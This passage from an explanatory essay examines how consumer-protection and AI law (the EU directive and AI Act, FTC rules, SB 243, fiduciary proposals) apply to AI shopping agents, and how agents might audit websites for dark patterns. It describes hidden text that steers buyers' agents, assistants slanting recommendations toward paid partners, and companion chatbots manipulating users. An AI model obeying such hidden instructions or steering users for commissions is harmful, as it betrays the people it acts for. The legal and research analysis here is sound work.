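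The Act defines a user as a person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. If a deceptive page misled a traveller's agent, the traveller would have to argue that the page impaired their own decision, made through a tool. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about access to Amazon, but under a different statute in a different legal system.

This gap may hardly matter for dark patterns aimed at people. The test under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is whether a practice is likely to distort an average consumer's decisions, so a fake countdown on a public page can break the rule even if one particular visitor was an agent. The directive is harder to apply to traps built only for agents. Text that people can't see doesn't mislead an average consumer who reads the page, and the directive has no standard for an average agent.

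American law has the same weakness, but its ban on unfair practices may offer a way around it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits both deceptive and unfair practices. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, a test that is hard to apply to instructions only software can read. But a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A user whose agent obeyed invisible text had little chance of avoiding the loss, although the seller could reply that the user should have checked the basket.

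The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to get a customer's express informed consent before charging for a subscription that renews automatically. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

In the study by Nitu and colleagues, agents bought newspaper subscriptions to enter a prize draw, and no person had read the terms. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, software can form a contract for its user even if nobody reviews what it does. Such a subscription could therefore be a valid contract even though the customer never gave informed consent to the charge. Courts would have to decide whether an agent can give that consent for its user.

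### If the assistant's owner does the steering

Other rules apply to the company that runs the assistant. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that deceives a traveller into overpaying by $700 might meet these conditions, but one that steers a reader towards one $8 thriller over another almost certainly wouldn't. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising also isn't in itself harmful manipulation. The ban is even harder to apply if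 a seller's chatbot manipulates a buyer's agent, because its wording refers to the behaviour of people.

In the United States, companies mainly have to disclose that they are advertising. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how the agency applies Section 5, anyone who recommends a product should disclose a payment that would affect how people judge the recommendation. Breaking a public promise can also be deceptive, so the FTC might be able to enforce OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

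But in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a label and a warning left most of the model's influence in place. Labels can also disappear when an agent does the shopping. A shop may mark a product as sponsored, and the agent may then recommend it to the user without passing on the label. The shop disclosed the sponsorship, and the seller paid the agent's maker nothing, so it is unclear who should have told the user.

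California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

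Legislators removed an earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. The law therefore has no specific rule against a companion that responds to a goodbye by hinting that it has something more to say, which was the most effective tactic in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. The law also excludes customer service bots. Because it protects people who talk to a companion, it doesn't help when a seller deceives a shopping agent.

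The EU may fill some of these gaps with the planned Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, after which the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text. A clause stating that deceiving a consumer's agent counts as deceiving the consumer would settle much of the uncertainty.

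### A duty of loyalty

None of these rules requires an assistant to put its user first. Some researchers have proposed "loyal" or "fiduciary" AI, modelled on the duties of lawyers and trustees, who must act in a client's interests and avoid conflicts with their own. Lazar and colleagues suggest that an agent could carry a credential certifying that it owes its user this duty.

Suppose an assistant earns a commission on one airline's tickets. A strict duty of loyalty would forbid the commission, while a looser one would allow it only if the assistant would have recommended the same flight without it. Either could cover Li's headphones example, in which a slanted question led the shopper to a worse product although nobody said anything false. Disclosure rules and bans on false advertising can easily miss such cases.

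The duty would bind the agent's maker rather than the seller, so it wouldn't prohibit sellers from tricking agents. But if it came with a duty of care, as it does for trustees, the maker might have to compensate a user whose agent repeatedly paid for insurance the user didn't want. That would give the maker a reason to invest in defences.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a basic objection to similar proposals for online platforms in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a company funded by advertising can't easily serve both shareholders and users when their interests conflict. A law could put users first, but the company would then need another source of income. If an assistant earned $3 a month per user from commissions, a strict duty might turn a free service into one that costs $3 a month. Many people might prefer to keep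 the free service and accept a known conflict of interest. But if one click counted as consent, companies could get consent from almost everyone.

It is also hard to say what loyalty requires. Someone who asks for another video late at night may regret it the next day. An agent could show loyalty by following the request, or by refusing it based on its own guess about the user's real interests. Letting users write down their limits in advance would help, but few people will foresee every case.

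Other people need protection from loyal agents too. An agent that served only its user might reserve every second-hand bicycle in town while the user decided, or email a thousand strangers to find one who would answer. Lawyers can't lie to a court for a client, and a duty of loyalty for agents would need similar limits.

Enforcement may be the hardest part. A regulator could give the assistant the same request with and without information about commissions and compare the recommendations. A difference would be strong evidence of disloyalty. But this test could miss a preference for the company's partners that was trained into the model, so the regulator would also need access to the training data and instructions.

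### Can agents look for dark patterns?

Regulators must find violations before they can enforce rules on web design, and people are slow at checking websites. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested whether an AI agent could check the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people tell these companies to delete their data or stop selling it, so brokers have a reason to make the request form tedious.

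The agent had to find the form, work through the whole request, collect evidence and classify any dark patterns. The researchers examined how consistently it completed requests, whether its classifications were reliable and reproducible, and when it failed or judged badly. They found that such audits are feasible but have limits.

When a request fails, the site may have obstructed the agent, or the agent may be bad at filling in forms. TrickyArena had a related problem, because it counted agents that got stuck as having escaped the dark pattern. An auditor that made the opposite mistake, and blamed sites for the agent's own failures, would accuse honest companies.

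Even a fairly accurate auditor would raise many false alarms. Suppose 91 of the 456 sites use a certain dark pattern, and the agent detects it on 80 per cent of them but also wrongly reports it on 10 per cent of the other 365. It would then flag about 73 sites correctly and 37 wrongly, so about a third of its flags would be false. These rates are invented, but the models that looked for dark patterns in DECEPTICON were often wrong.

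A regulator could have people check the flagged sites before acting. In the example, they would visit 110 sites instead of 456 but miss 18 offenders. Websites could also recognise the auditing agent and block it or show it a cleaner page. A regulator would therefore need to make some audits look like ordinary visits, the same disguise Amazon accuses Perplexity of using.
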